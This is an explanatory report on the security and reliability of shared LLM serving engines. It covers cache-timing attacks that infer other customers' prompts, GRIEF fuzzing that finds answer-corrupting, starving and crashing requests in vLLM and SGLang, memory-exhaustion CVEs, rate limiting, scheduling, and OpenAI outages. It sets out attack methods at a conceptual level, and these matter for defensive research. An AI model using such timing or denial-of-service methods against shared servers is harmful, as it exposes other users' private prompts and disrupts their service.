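Separate caches also use more memory. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, instructions of 2,000 tokens occupy about 655 MB of cache. If 100 customers each need their own copy, the copies occupy 65.5 GB, more than a third of the 180 GB that four 80 GB GPUs have left after loading the weights.

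### Sharing only harmless text

SafeKV, a system from Chu and colleagues, tries to recover some of this reuse by keeping only sensitive text private. Every new block starts private. In the background, simple rules detect things like phone numbers and email addresses, a small language model checks for less obvious personal details, and a larger model classifies the doubtful cases. Blocks that pass become available to all users. If the system later detects an unusual burst of requests for a shared block, it makes the block private again.

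SafeKV handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as separate caches. According to Abu Bakar, it also reduced the extra delay on a 235-billion-parameter model from 50.41 to 11.74 percent and stopped over 94 percent of attacks on average. Its protection depends on correctly identifying what is sensitive. If it misses a name, that name stays exposed until the monitoring detects a problem. Revealing that someone used a piece of text can also be harmful even when the text itself is harmless. A public web page about a disease contains no personal details, but an employer might want to know which employee asked about it.

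KVGov, Addagada's system, divides each prompt at a point that the operator chooses. Text before that point, such as an application's standard instructions, stays in a shared cache. KVGov adds the customer's salt at the first private block, which keeps the cache from that point on separate for each customer. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates 41.2 milliseconds to the first token, compared with 32.8 with everything cached and 149.6 with nothing cached. This keeps about 93 percent of the benefit of caching, which falls to 63 percent with only 1,500 shared tokens.

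These are calculations from the measurements on the A100, and KVGov's protection was tested in simulation, where salting reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in 1,000 trials. But vLLM's own salt always starts at the first block, so operators can't divide prompts this way without changing the engine. An attacker can also still find out that someone has used a particular template, which matters if the template is secret.

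### Delaying the answer

Yan and Zhang's Mirage keeps all text in a shared cache and hides cache hits by delaying answers. Someone reconstructing a prompt has to try many different continuations of the same beginning, so Mirage counts these for each user. By default, the defence starts when a user sends a second new continuation of a sensitive text soon after the first. Mirage then makes answers to further requests with that beginning as slow as nearly all uncached ones. It delays the whole answer by the same amount, so the gaps between words look normal, and the GPU can work on other requests in the meantime.

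The defences were compared on a 14-billion-parameter model using three published attacks. The first uses the delay to guess the next token, the second uses it to guess a patient's name and condition, and the third uses the order of answers, as PromptPeek does.

| Defence | Next token, from delay | Name and condition, from delay | Next token, from order | Time to first token, public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
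| None | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% | Baseline |
| Separate caches | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 44 to 46% longer |
| A salt for each customer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44 to 46% longer |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | About the same |
| Mirage | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% | At most 1.5% longer |

The percentages are the share of secrets each attack recovered. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the first token of the response to a sensitive request took about 150 milliseconds in normal use and 418 milliseconds after Mirage detected an attack.

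Mirage comes with a mathematical guarantee that, once it is delaying answers, no test of a single answer's timing can beat guessing by more than a small amount. Yan and Zhang estimated that amount from measurements at 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee assumes that Mirage has recognised the text as sensitive and that the pace of the later words reveals nothing more.

The protection does not cover the first guess, which Mirage answers without a delay so that ordinary users don't have to wait. One guess is of little use for reconstructing an unknown prompt, but it may be enough to check whether the bank's assistant has handled a particular account. Operators can delay the first guess too, but then every sensitive request takes about 417 milliseconds.

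### Where the saved time goes

In November 2026 Sun and Xiao showed that a cache match also speeds up the requests queued behind it, so hiding the delay of the matching request isn't enough. An engine works through its queue in steps, each handling a limited number of tokens, and starts each step as soon as the last one ends. When part of a request is cached, the engine has less work to do and reaches the requests behind it sooner. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a match of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

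An attacker can therefore surround a guess with short requests of their own and watch when those finish, without looking at the answer to the guess. Sun and Xiao counted the steps these requests took, which is less sensitive to traffic than measuring milliseconds. They score an attack by its advantage, the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability that they give the same answer when it isn't. Answering at random scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1.

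A match of one 16-token block normally saves so little time that measuring the delay of the guess itself gave the attacker an advantage of only 0.07. But the attacker can choose the sizes of the surrounding requests so that, if the block isn't cached, its 16 extra tokens no longer fit into a step and push later requests into the next one. Because a step took about 156 milliseconds, this delay was easier to detect, and the advantage rose to 0.987. For single blocks, the attack worked only when no one else was using the engine.

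The indirect signal also revealed longer texts under load. With traffic recorded from an Azure service, at up to half of the engine's capacity, one guess gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The direct signal, which is the delay of the guess itself, gave at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at these loads. This agrees with Abu Bakar's finding that traffic hides the direct signal, but traffic doesn't protect against the indirect one.

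The new attack became less reliable above half of capacity because the engine had often discarded the victim's text. With a 70-billion-parameter model at half of capacity, the advantage was about 0.45. The attack also only confirms guesses, and rare false alarms matter when most guesses are wrong. If one candidate text in 1,000 is really in the cache, Sun and Xiao can guarantee only that a positive result is right at least 14 percent of the time.

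In another, realistic test, a victim asked questions through a program that finds relevant passages in Wikipedia and adds them to the prompt. An attacker who knew when the victim asked could tell, in 97 percent of cases on an idle server and 85 percent at half capacity, which of four passages the program had found first. The passages were public, so a system such as SafeKV could well have classed them as harmless.

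Defences that hide only the matching request left the attacker's advantage at 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. Mirage was not among the designs examined, but it leaves the GPU free to serve other requests, and this attack detects that saving. Random delays helped little. KVGov can vary each answer's timing by about 20 milliseconds, but the advantage under load stayed above 0.98. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle engine took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, depending on the length of the match and how the attacker arranged the requests.

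### The limit on hidden sharing

Sun and Xiao then asked whether any defence could hide hits and still let customers benefit from them. Their definition of security compares two versions of the same traffic, which differ only in whether a victim sends texts that other accounts also use or random text of the same length. A defence is (β, ε)-secure if, for all possible traffic and every group of other accounts within the rate limit β, the probability of anything the group could observe differs by at most ε between the two versions. If ε is 0, no such group can tell the versions apart.

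Now take an honest customer whose answers start sooner because k other accounts use the same text. Replace the text with random text in one of those accounts after another. Each replacement changes what the customer can observe by at most ε, so all of them together change it by at most kε. At the end nobody else uses the text, and the customer gets the service without any sharing. The customer's average benefit from sharing therefore has a limit:

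benefit ≤ R × k × ε

R is the range of possible benefits. If sharing can save at most 1 second, 10 other accounts use the text, and ε is 0.01, the average saving is at most 0.1 seconds. If ε is 0, the customer saves nothing.

The limit is loose for popular text. With 100 other accounts and the same ε, it allows the full second. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out sharing very common text while leaking little about each account, but it doesn't give a method for doing so.

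The proof holds however the provider uses customers' identities, but it relies on assumptions about the customers. The customer who benefits must stay within the rate limit. The accounts that share text must receive answers of fixed length, and their later requests may depend on when answers arrive but not on what they contain. Real conversations violate this last condition because people respond to what they read. Sun and Xiao exclude such behaviour because it could reveal a secret even if every customer had a separate cache.

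A single engine could in theory hide cache hits perfectly. It would schedule every request as if no customer's prompt ever matched another's, skip the work it didn't need, and hold each answer until its scheduled time. Only the provider would benefit, because the GPU would be idle for longer and use less electricity. The engine would need very exact timing, and a request's answer could not depend on which other requests were in its batch, which vLLM 0.26 doesn't guarantee.

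The provider would also have to add a pause to every step that might contain a cache hit, because it knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken. In one illustrative calculation for a busy server, these pauses cancelled out the time saved by a 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds, and the added delay kept growing after that.

Sun and Xiao therefore advise providers to use a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another, and to treat any wider sharing as a decision to accept a leak. Often the provider can't identify those groups. A reseller's account may serve thousands of strangers, and a company's account may include departments that have to keep secrets from each other. Only the reseller or the company knows the groups, so its software has to send the right key for the group with every request. The more groups there are, the more often the engine has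 to compute and store the same text again.

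## Valid requests that corrupt or starve other users' requests

People who share an inference engine can infer one another's prompts from response times. One person's request can also delay everyone else's answers or crash the engine, and it may even change what the other answers say. Such a request can be valid, and the server often reports no error.

Ordinary tests tend to miss these faults because they send one request at a time and check the answer. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (May 2026), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues presented GRIEF, a tool that tests an engine with many overlapping requests. They assumed the attacker was a normal customer who can choose only what to send and when.

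### How GRIEF searches for faults

GRIEF is a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by trying many slightly altered inputs. It alters traces, which are timed lists of events such as sending a request, cancelling it, disconnecting or waiting. Most fuzzers instead alter the bytes of a file or the text of a single request.

The prompts in a trace are artificial. Each starts with text that other prompts share, so that the engine reuses its prefix cache, and ends with text of its own. GRIEF can resend an identical prompt at a different time or alongside different requests, and any change in the answer must then come from the engine.

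The search runs in a loop:

1. GRIEF runs a trace on a live server and records delays, errors, memory use and what happens in the KV cache.
2. It keeps the traces that caused something odd or put the server under unusual pressure.
3. It alters these traces by shifting the times, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two traces. It may, for instance, line up a part that fills the cache with a part that sends a burst of requests.
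4. It runs the new traces and starts again.

Besides crashes, which are easy to detect, GRIEF looks for requests that time out, unusually long delays, garbled answers, and cache memory that the engine fails to free after a request ends.

Wrong answers are harder to detect because a healthy engine can answer the same prompt in different ways. GRIEF turns off random sampling of tokens, but a little variation remains. The GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the engine picks, and the rest of the answer may change as well.

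GRIEF therefore replays each suspicious trace and finds the first token at which the two answers differ. It compares the probabilities that the model gave both tokens during the replay:

Δ = log P(token in the replay) − log P(original token)

If the original token is among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF treats the difference as normal. Suppose the original answer had "begin" and the replay has "start". If their probabilities are 0.40 and 0.41, Δ is about 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If they are 0.001 and 0.90, Δ is 6.8, far too large for rounding to explain.

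GRIEF can also track individual cache blocks, which sometimes exposes a fault before any answer has changed. It reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the repeat runs.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on vLLM and eight on SGLang, using a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters so that each run was fast:

| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by the engines' developers |
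|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data or answers | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Requests that slow down others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crashes and hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table adds up to 13 faults, but the paper's abstract gives 15. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026), a university article from July, gives 16. All three sources give ten confirmed faults, so that is the safest number to use.

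### Answers that are wrong but fluent

The researchers tested how one of the KV cache faults affects users by giving school maths problems to a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times next to a normal request, and ten times next to a request that triggers the fault. They have not published the trigger.

Some answers changed when a request ran next to the trigger, but none changed next to a normal request. One problem asks how many baby outfits a woman has after receiving 24 from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. When this request ran alone, the model always gave the correct answer, 87. Next to the trigger, it always answered 63 because it left out the friend's 24. The wrong answer was as well written as the right one, and the server reported success.

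At least one of the changed answers followed a correct calculation. In a problem about chicken feed, the model reached the correct answer, 20, but kept checking its work until the text was cut off. The scoring program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer.

*Submit #801297* (Zyz3366, 2026), the original bug report, attributes the bug to leftover data. When a request ends, vLLM returns its cache blocks to the common pool without clearing them, and according to the report, the next request can read the old data. One user's conversation could then affect another's answer or appear in it word for word. Brachfeld's article also mentions a private prompt that appeared in another user's session.

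Others dispute this explanation. The public entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-7141 in GCVE (2026), is labeled "disputed" and notes that the proposed patch did not fix the problem. It quotes a third party who suspects that ordinary rounding differences between batches are the cause.

Two details in the paper fit the rounding explanation. When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with unrelated texts, the victims' wrong answers did not change, although different leftovers should normally have different effects. In the problem about baby outfits, the two answers first diverge where one has "24 times 2" and the other has "24 multiplied by 2". A choice between two such similar phrases could well be close to a tie.

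But GRIEF's probability check is meant to dismiss close ties, and a normal request in the same batch changed nothing. Zhao and colleagues also report that the developers confirmed all seven faults of this type. vLLM has an optional mode that makes results independent of the batch. If the wrong answers persisted in that mode, rounding could not be the cause.

The dispute matters most for privacy, because rounding would reveal nothing about other users' conversations. In either case, the person who got 63 instead of 87 received a wrong answer only because of what someone else sent at the same moment.

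### One request that stops everyone else's

The second experiment is easier to interpret. Eight simulated users sent requests to vLLM continuously. An attacker then joined for 47 minutes and repeatedly sent the same valid request, one at a time.

| | Before | During the attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests that received a first token | 3,618 | 16 | 3,552 |
| Median time to first token | 12.1 ms | 18.8 s | 12.2 ms |
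| Slowest 1 percent took at least | 26.8 ms | 30.7 s | 23.4 ms |

The median rose about 1,550-fold (the paper gives 1,361), but this understates the damage because it covers only the 16 requests that received a first token. After those, no user received one until the attack ended. The server kept running and reported no error.

vLLM's engine core, the process that decides what the GPU does next, runs on a CPU. The attacker's request gave it more work at every decoding step. Kernel traces show that the operating system kept interrupting the engine core to run other programs, which left the GPU idle in the gaps. Every user's request depends on the engine core, so all of them stalled together. This problem is different from the delay a long request can always cause for those behind it, which engines can limit by, for example, splitting long prompts into pieces.

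CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9540 (GCVE-0-2026-9540)* (2026), a catalogue entry from May, may describe this fault, but it has too little detail to be sure. The entry covers a flaw that makes vLLM 0.19.0 unavailable to its users, reported by the same person who reported the disputed cache flaw. A fix was awaiting the project's approval at the time.

### A mix of requests that crashes the engine

The third experiment involved adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task. An operator can load one large model with several adapters and serve each customer a different version from the same GPUs.

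GRIEF found a way to crash SGLang in about two minutes. The 53-event trace combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, requests for several adapters, and a burst of arrivals. SGLang handled each condition on its own, but together they made the scheduler lose track of which adapters were loaded. It then assembled a batch that the engine could not run, and the server process stopped. Replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

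The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, and the server answered other requests normally in between. An engineer reading the logs would see ordinary activity until the crash. Without a recording of the exact sequence of requests, it would be very hard to find the cause.

vLLM had a similar bug in speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Red Hat's *Bug 2497515 (CVE-2026-54234)* (2026) explains that a valid combination of requests could make the engine pick a token number just past the end of the vocabulary. The model had no entry for that number, so the GPU process crashed and every request it was working on failed. Version 0.24.0 fixed this.

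After a crash, a model with 70 billion parameters needs more than two minutes to restart. An attacker who can crash the server within ten seconds each time it comes back could keep it out of service almost permanently.

### How common these bugs are

GRIEF's experiments are small, covering two engines, models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and mostly a single H100 GPU. Zhao and colleagues argue that using a small model on fast hardware makes the results more convincing, because server overload can't explain them. This is fair for showing that the faults exist, but the same delay would be a smaller multiple on a large model, which takes much longer than 12 milliseconds to produce a first token even under good conditions. The researchers also did not test any commercial services, which have rate limits and monitoring that the test servers lacked.

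Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, give a broader picture. They studied 929 bugs that users had reported in five engines up to December 2024: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. Some bugs had more than one symptom:

| Symptom | All stages | While serving requests |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 (65%) | 363 (55%) |
| Unexpected output | 122 (13%) | 121 (18%) |
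| A feature fails | 107 (11%) | 93 (14%) |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 53 (6%) | 53 (8%) |
| The engine hangs | 35 (4%) | 30 (5%) |
| Silent internal error | 12 (1%) | 4 (1%) |

About 41 percent of the causes were mistakes in the engine's own functions, such as a wrongly implemented algorithm. Another 29 percent came from the environment, for example an incompatible GPU or library version, and 23 percent from configuration. Input/output problems and resource management problems each made up about 4 percent.

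Only 39 bugs came from handling several requests at once and 11 from managing the cache, the two areas where GRIEF found most of its faults. Such bugs may be rare, but the study could count only those that people had noticed and reported. Among bugs that produced wrong text, the most common sign was garbled characters, which anyone can see. A user who reads a fluent answer of 63 instead of 87 will probably blame the model, as the GRIEF team points out in Brachfeld's article. The answer may also be right when the user tries again, because the other requests in the batch have changed. GRIEF found seven faults of this kind in 16 hours, which suggests the bug reports undercount them.

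### Why limits on requests per minute fail

Web companies commonly protect their servers by limiting how many requests each customer can send per minute. This works if requests use roughly the same amount of computing resources. With a large model, one request can easily use a thousand times as much as another.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a short question and its answer might use 131 tokens and 43 MB of cache, while a conversation of the maximum length (131,072 tokens) uses 43 GB. Each counts as one request, but the long one also slows every decoding step for the others in its batch, because the GPU has to read those 43 GB on top of the 140 GB of weights.

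Suppose the operator allows 60 requests per minute and the engine can read 5,000 tokens per second, or 300,000 per minute. A customer can stay within the limit and still send 7.9 million tokens per minute by making every prompt the maximum length. That is 26 times what the engine can handle. To prevent this, the operator would have to lower the limit to two requests per minute, which would make the service useless for someone asking short questions.

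Limiting simultaneous requests doesn't solve the problem either, because GRIEF's attacker never had more than one in progress. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) also describes attacks on the serving software rather than the model. On average, these attacks made the first token 20 to 280 times slower to arrive than earlier attacks had, and cost the attacker 30 to 40 percent less.

### Flaws that use up a server's memory

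Some requests use excessive resources only because of a bug. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, October 2026) reported a flaw in how vLLM handles images, CVE-2026-116177. Image files are compressed, so a small file can unpack into an enormous picture. At 3 bytes per pixel, a picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels takes up 7.5 GB of memory. Image software limits the number of pixels to prevent this, but vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL model family changed that limit for the whole program when it started, and the server would then accept images of any size.

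Anyone who could reach a server running vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24 could crash it by using up its main memory, without logging in. The flaw has a severity of 7.5. Operators who kept vLLM up to date were probably safe before they heard of it, because version 0.25.0 contains the fix and a security notice from August already refers to 0.26.0.

A month later, a similar flaw in LMDeploy, CVE-2026-137657, became public. It affects versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0, according to OffSeq's entry (2026). The flaw is in the component that passes requests between machines when prefill and decode run separately. One of the component's endpoints, meant for preparing connections, allocated memory without limit and required no login. The flaw's severity score is 8.7, or 7.5 on an older version of the scale. Nobody had reported an attack by 27 November, the day after publication.

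The August notice, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026), describes a flaw in vLLM that existed despite its limits. Two vLLM addresses that turn token numbers back into text did so before checking whether the request was too long. A customer could therefore make the server process far more data than the limits allowed.

### Budgets in tokens

The obvious improvement on counting requests is to count tokens. Each customer gets a budget, say 100,000 tokens per minute, and the tokens in each request and its response count against it. In the example above, the long conversation uses a thousand times as much of the budget as the short question, which is about right.

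Nobody knows the length of an answer in advance. The operator can count each answer against the customer's limit after it finishes, but then a customer can start many long answers before the first one is counted. Or the operator can reserve the maximum length at the start and return the unused part afterwards, but then customers with short answers reach their limit too early. The second option is usually safer because returning the unused part corrects the error within seconds.

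Token counts are also an imperfect measure of the resources a request uses. Suppose two customers each send a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which fills about 33 GB of cache. One asks for a single word and the other for 4,000 tokens. The second request has only 4 percent more tokens, but at 25 tokens per second it keeps its 33 GB occupied for another 160 seconds. A better budget would give output tokens more weight, especially in long conversations, and give less weight to text already in the prefix cache, which takes the engine very little work.

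A token budget would not have stopped the attacks that exploit bugs. The oversized image used main memory, LMDeploy's connection address didn't process tokens, and GRIEF's attacker overloaded the processor that runs the engine core. For these attacks, the operator needs separate limits on image size, main memory and unusual request options, and the server has to check them before processing a request.

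### Deciding what to run and when

A budget limits each customer, but together customers can still request more than the engine can handle. With admission control, the server estimates what a request will need before starting it, and queues or rejects it if there isn't room. On four GPUs, the Llama model has room for four conversations of maximum length. If the server admits a fifth, every conversation slows down because the engine has to discard cached work and redo it.

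The estimate, like the budget, depends on the length of the answer, which the server doesn't know in advance. A server that reserves space for the longest possible answer wastes most of its memory, as the engines before vLLM did, but one that reserves less will sometimes run out. Refusing requests is also unpopular, though a quick refusal lets the customer's software try another server instead of waiting half an hour on a request that hangs.

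Even with admission control, the first customer to arrive can take all the space. A fair scheduler keeps a running total of the tokens it has processed for each customer and always serves the one with the lowest total. When customers return after a break, the scheduler raises their totals to the lowest among the active customers, so that nobody can build up credit while idle and then take over the engine.

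Suppose nine customers equally share an engine that reads 5,000 tokens per second, so each can count on about 556 tokens per second. A 131,072-token prompt, which would take 26 seconds on an idle engine, takes about four minutes. Another customer's 500-token question takes about a second, instead of waiting up to 26 seconds for the long prompt to finish. Most of the delay falls on the customer who sent the long prompt.

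Fair scheduling has gaps too. It can divide computing time more easily than memory, because a long conversation's cache stays in memory until the conversation ends or the engine discards the cache. It also depends on identifying customers correctly. Someone with ten accounts gets ten shares, and thousands of users have to split one share if they all go through a reseller's single account.

A scheduling rule inside the engine would not have helped GRIEF's eight victims because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, no such rule can work while the operating system is not running the engine. Software outside the engine would have to detect that first tokens had stopped arriving, even though there were no errors, and cancel the request responsible. In that experiment, the attacker's request would have been easy to identify because it was the only one still making progress.

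### Separate pools

An operator can also limit the damage by dividing the servers into pools, such as one for very long prompts, one for new customers and one for everyone else. An attack or crash in one pool then affects only the customers in that pool, even if the engine's code has bugs.

Pools are expensive, because each needs its own copy of the model. A copy of the 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs at $3.50 an hour each costs about $123,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. Small pools also run smaller batches, so each GPU does less work, and a pool for long prompts may be idle while the main one has a queue. A large provider with hundreds of copies can divide them into pools at little extra cost. A company with two copies can do little more than reserve one for its most important application.

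Dividing by feature may give the most protection for the effort. Most of the faults above need something that many customers never use, such as images, adapters or an unusual request option. If only one pool accepts these, an attack that relies on them can't reach the others. A small operator can get part of this protection for free by switching off whatever its customers don't need. Ferris similarly advises anyone who can't upgrade vLLM immediately to require a login and restrict who may send images.

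## A cluster too large for its control software: OpenAI's outage of December 2024

Separate pools limit the damage one customer can do, but not the damage from a mistake the provider makes in every pool at once. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring program on all its clusters. That afternoon, the installation caused an outage of ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. The outage did not involve an attack or a fault in the models.

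### How a monitoring program stopped ChatGPT

A Kubernetes cluster has a data plane and a control plane. The data plane consists of the machines, called nodes, that run the containers, including those with inference engines. The control plane starts and moves containers and keeps a record of which nodes they run on. Other programs read or change that record through the control plane's API servers, which are unrelated to the API server that receives users' prompts. If the control plane fails, containers already running should continue.

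According to *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), OpenAI's account of the outage, the company had hundreds of clusters, some with thousands of nodes. A new program ran on every node and was supposed to make the clusters more reliable by collecting detailed measurements of their control planes. It made each node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and in most of the large clusters these requests overwhelmed the servers.

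Users might have noticed little if the data plane had really been independent of the control plane. But programs in a cluster find one another through DNS, a lookup service that translates names into network addresses, and OpenAI's DNS depended on the control plane. Each node kept copies of recent answers, so lookups kept working for up to 20 minutes while the installation continued on other clusters. When the copies expired, services could no longer find each other, and their new lookups added to the load.

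| Time (PST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | The change enters the deployment system |
| 2:51 pm | Installation on the clusters begins |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts reach the engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Users notice the first problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 pm | Installation finishes on the last cluster |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers start moving traffic away from affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The outage is at its worst |
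| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 5:36 pm | The API has largely recovered |
| 5:45 pm | ChatGPT has largely recovered |
| 7:01 pm | ChatGPT and Sora have fully recovered |
| 7:38 pm | The API and all clusters have fully recovered |

The engineers knew the cause three minutes after the first alert, but needed another 80 minutes to restore a single cluster. To remove the program, they had to send a command to the API servers, which were too overloaded to respond. They simultaneously shrank the clusters so that fewer nodes sent requests, blocked network access to the API servers, and gave those servers more resources. Together, these measures eventually restored the engineers' access to the servers.

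OpenAI's report explains why DNS lookups failed late but not why the DNS servers had no answers left, a detail that Mauskop (2024) questions in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*. He works at Render, a company that hosts ordinary web software and had a similar outage in January 2022. He writes that DNS servers keep their answers in memory and need the Kubernetes API servers only when they start. Render's DNS servers ran on the control plane's machines, where a common set-up tool puts them by default, and could not start again after engineers rebooted those machines. Mauskop had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's outage, but he suspects that its DNS servers also restarted, either because of the overload or because engineers were enlarging the API servers.

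### Why the test passed

OpenAI had tried the program the day before on a staging cluster, a copy of the live system for testing changes, and found no problem. The fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

Mauskop describes how this can happen. A monitoring program often starts by asking which containers are running on its own node. Kubernetes' database doesn't sort its entries by node, so unless the API server can answer from memory, it reads the entries for the whole cluster and discards most of them. If a cluster has N nodes with p containers each, N nodes send a request and each request reads p × N entries:

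entries read = N × (p × N) = p × N²

Ten times as many nodes therefore cause a hundred times the load. OpenAI didn't publish its own figures, but suppose each node runs 10 containers and repeats its request every 30 seconds, and the API servers can read 5 million entries per second:

| Nodes | Entries per request | Entries per round | Time needed | Share of the 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.02 s | 0.07% |
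| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 2 s | 7% |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 250 million | 50 s | 167% |

The results from the first two clusters would not cause concern, but in the third, the API servers fall further behind with every round.

Before installing the new program, OpenAI had checked how much memory and processor time it would use in every cluster, but not how it would affect the API servers. OpenAI's engineers had described this kind of problem almost four years earlier in *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), which is about the company's research clusters. Traffic in those clusters grew with the square of the number of nodes and sometimes exceeded 1 GB per second. The engineers tried to keep programs that run on every node from contacting the API servers. Where that was impossible, they recommended putting a cache in between.

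Kubernetes has since become better at handling such requests. *How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, November 2025) reported a test with 130,000 nodes in which the API servers could reliably answer queries like "which containers are on this node?" from memory. Google also replaced the usual database with its own, which had to handle 13,000 updates per second just to track which nodes were alive. But Google Cloud's *Best practices for planning for large GKE clusters* still rules out automatic changes to the number of nodes in clusters of more than 15,000.

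### Why models are slow to come back

Once the cause of an outage is fixed, a large model takes minutes to restart, while a web company's containers can restart in seconds. After a large outage, many copies of the model may also have to start together. Suppose 1,000 copies, each with 140 GB of weights, load from shared storage that delivers 500 GB per second in total. Reading the weights then takes 280 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for a single copy reading at 2 GB per second. In December 2024, some of OpenAI's clusters remained impaired because many services were downloading files at the same time, and engineers had to intervene manually. OpenAI didn't say whether the files included model weights.

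Some of the fastest ways to start a model don't work after such an outage. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites systems that load even a trillion-parameter model in one or two seconds by copying the weights from another server already running it, which is impossible if every copy is down. *Foundry*'s own system stores the recorded GPU commands and compiled programs in a file, which cut the initialisation of a 235-billion-parameter model from 10 minutes to 3.9 seconds. The file doesn't depend on another running copy, so this saving should still be available after a general outage.

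Meanwhile, the copies that still work have to serve everyone. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated four copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and made one fail. Until the fourth was back, each of the other three had a third more work, and the average time to first token was 4.69 seconds, up from 1.16. Only 2.7 percent of the requests in that period had been running on the failed copy, but those lost their KV cache, and their users waited about 26 seconds for a first token.

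Automatic retries make the overload worse. Suppose a service can handle only 75 of every 100 requests, turns away the rest at random, and each user's software retries up to three times. The servers then receive about 250 attempts for every 100 original requests. When the service returns, the people waiting for it also tend to come back all at once, and the engines have to reprocess their long conversations from the beginning because the caches are empty.

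### The outage of June 2025

A later outage at OpenAI was less severe but lasted much longer. OpenAI traced it to a daily update of the operating system on its GPU servers. At 11:36 pm PDT on 9 June 2025, the update restarted the program that manages network connections. This conflicted with another networking program, and the affected servers lost all their network routes, which left their GPUs intact but unreachable.

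The error rate was only about 5 percent at 1:45 am. The worst period lasted from 2 to 8 am, and at its peak about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and 25 percent of API requests failed. Those hours are the working day in much of Europe, so rising demand probably used up the capacity that had made up for the affected servers overnight. Engineers began reinstalling the software on those servers at 2 am and finished restoring service at 3 pm, more than 15 hours after the outage began. They had no emergency tool for restoring the servers' connections, which slowed them down.

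Both outages began with a routine change that reached too many machines before anyone saw its effect, and each fault blocked the normal way of repairing it. In December most of the hardware was available but the control software was unavailable, whereas in June OpenAI had lost the use of many GPUs, so it couldn't simply move the traffic elsewhere.

### Ordinary mistakes and problems specific to AI

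The triggers of both outages could have happened at any large web company. Render's control planes failed in May 2024 because of a monitoring program too, without any AI involved. Several of OpenAI's outages in 2026 had similarly ordinary causes:

- On 12 February, a routine update deleted a setting needed to route requests, and successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35 percent. OpenAI (2026) noted that retries increased the traffic.
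- On 2 June, a new configuration made an internal service open connections to a shared system over and over. OpenAI (2026) reported that its coding agent Codex then rejected customers for exceeding limits they had not exceeded.
- On 25 July, engineers reversed a faulty configuration, but the deployment system automatically installed it again about an hour and a half later. OpenAI (2026) found a bug in the mechanism that should have blocked it.

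Two other outages came from the way model providers divide up their hardware. Any of a web shop's servers can usually handle any customer, but an engine that has loaded one model can't answer requests for another. Providers therefore keep moving GPUs between models, and each move takes an engine out of service while the new model loads.

On 10 February, paid ChatGPT users had errors for 105 minutes because one group of GPT-5.2 engines had not regained its full capacity after such a move. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers rejected some requests, switched off certain retries and added engines. They also borrowed capacity from another service tier, but some of it had an incompatible configuration and caused further errors.

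On 4 March, a safety mechanism paused the software that assigns GPUs to models. Other software kept queuing instructions based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, the system carried them all out at once, removing many engines from service. According to OpenAI (2026), the disruption lasted about 30 minutes, until engineers had reassigned the hardware by hand.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classified the causes of serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services up to February 2024. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2 percent, configuration for 24.5, bugs in code for 21.5, customers' use of the service for 14.1 and operating errors for 12.7. Conventional services have all of these problems too, but incidents in the generative AI services took 72 percent longer to bring under control.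 People rather than monitoring software reported 38.3 percent of them, compared with 13.7 percent in conventional services. Part of the difference may disappear with time, because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

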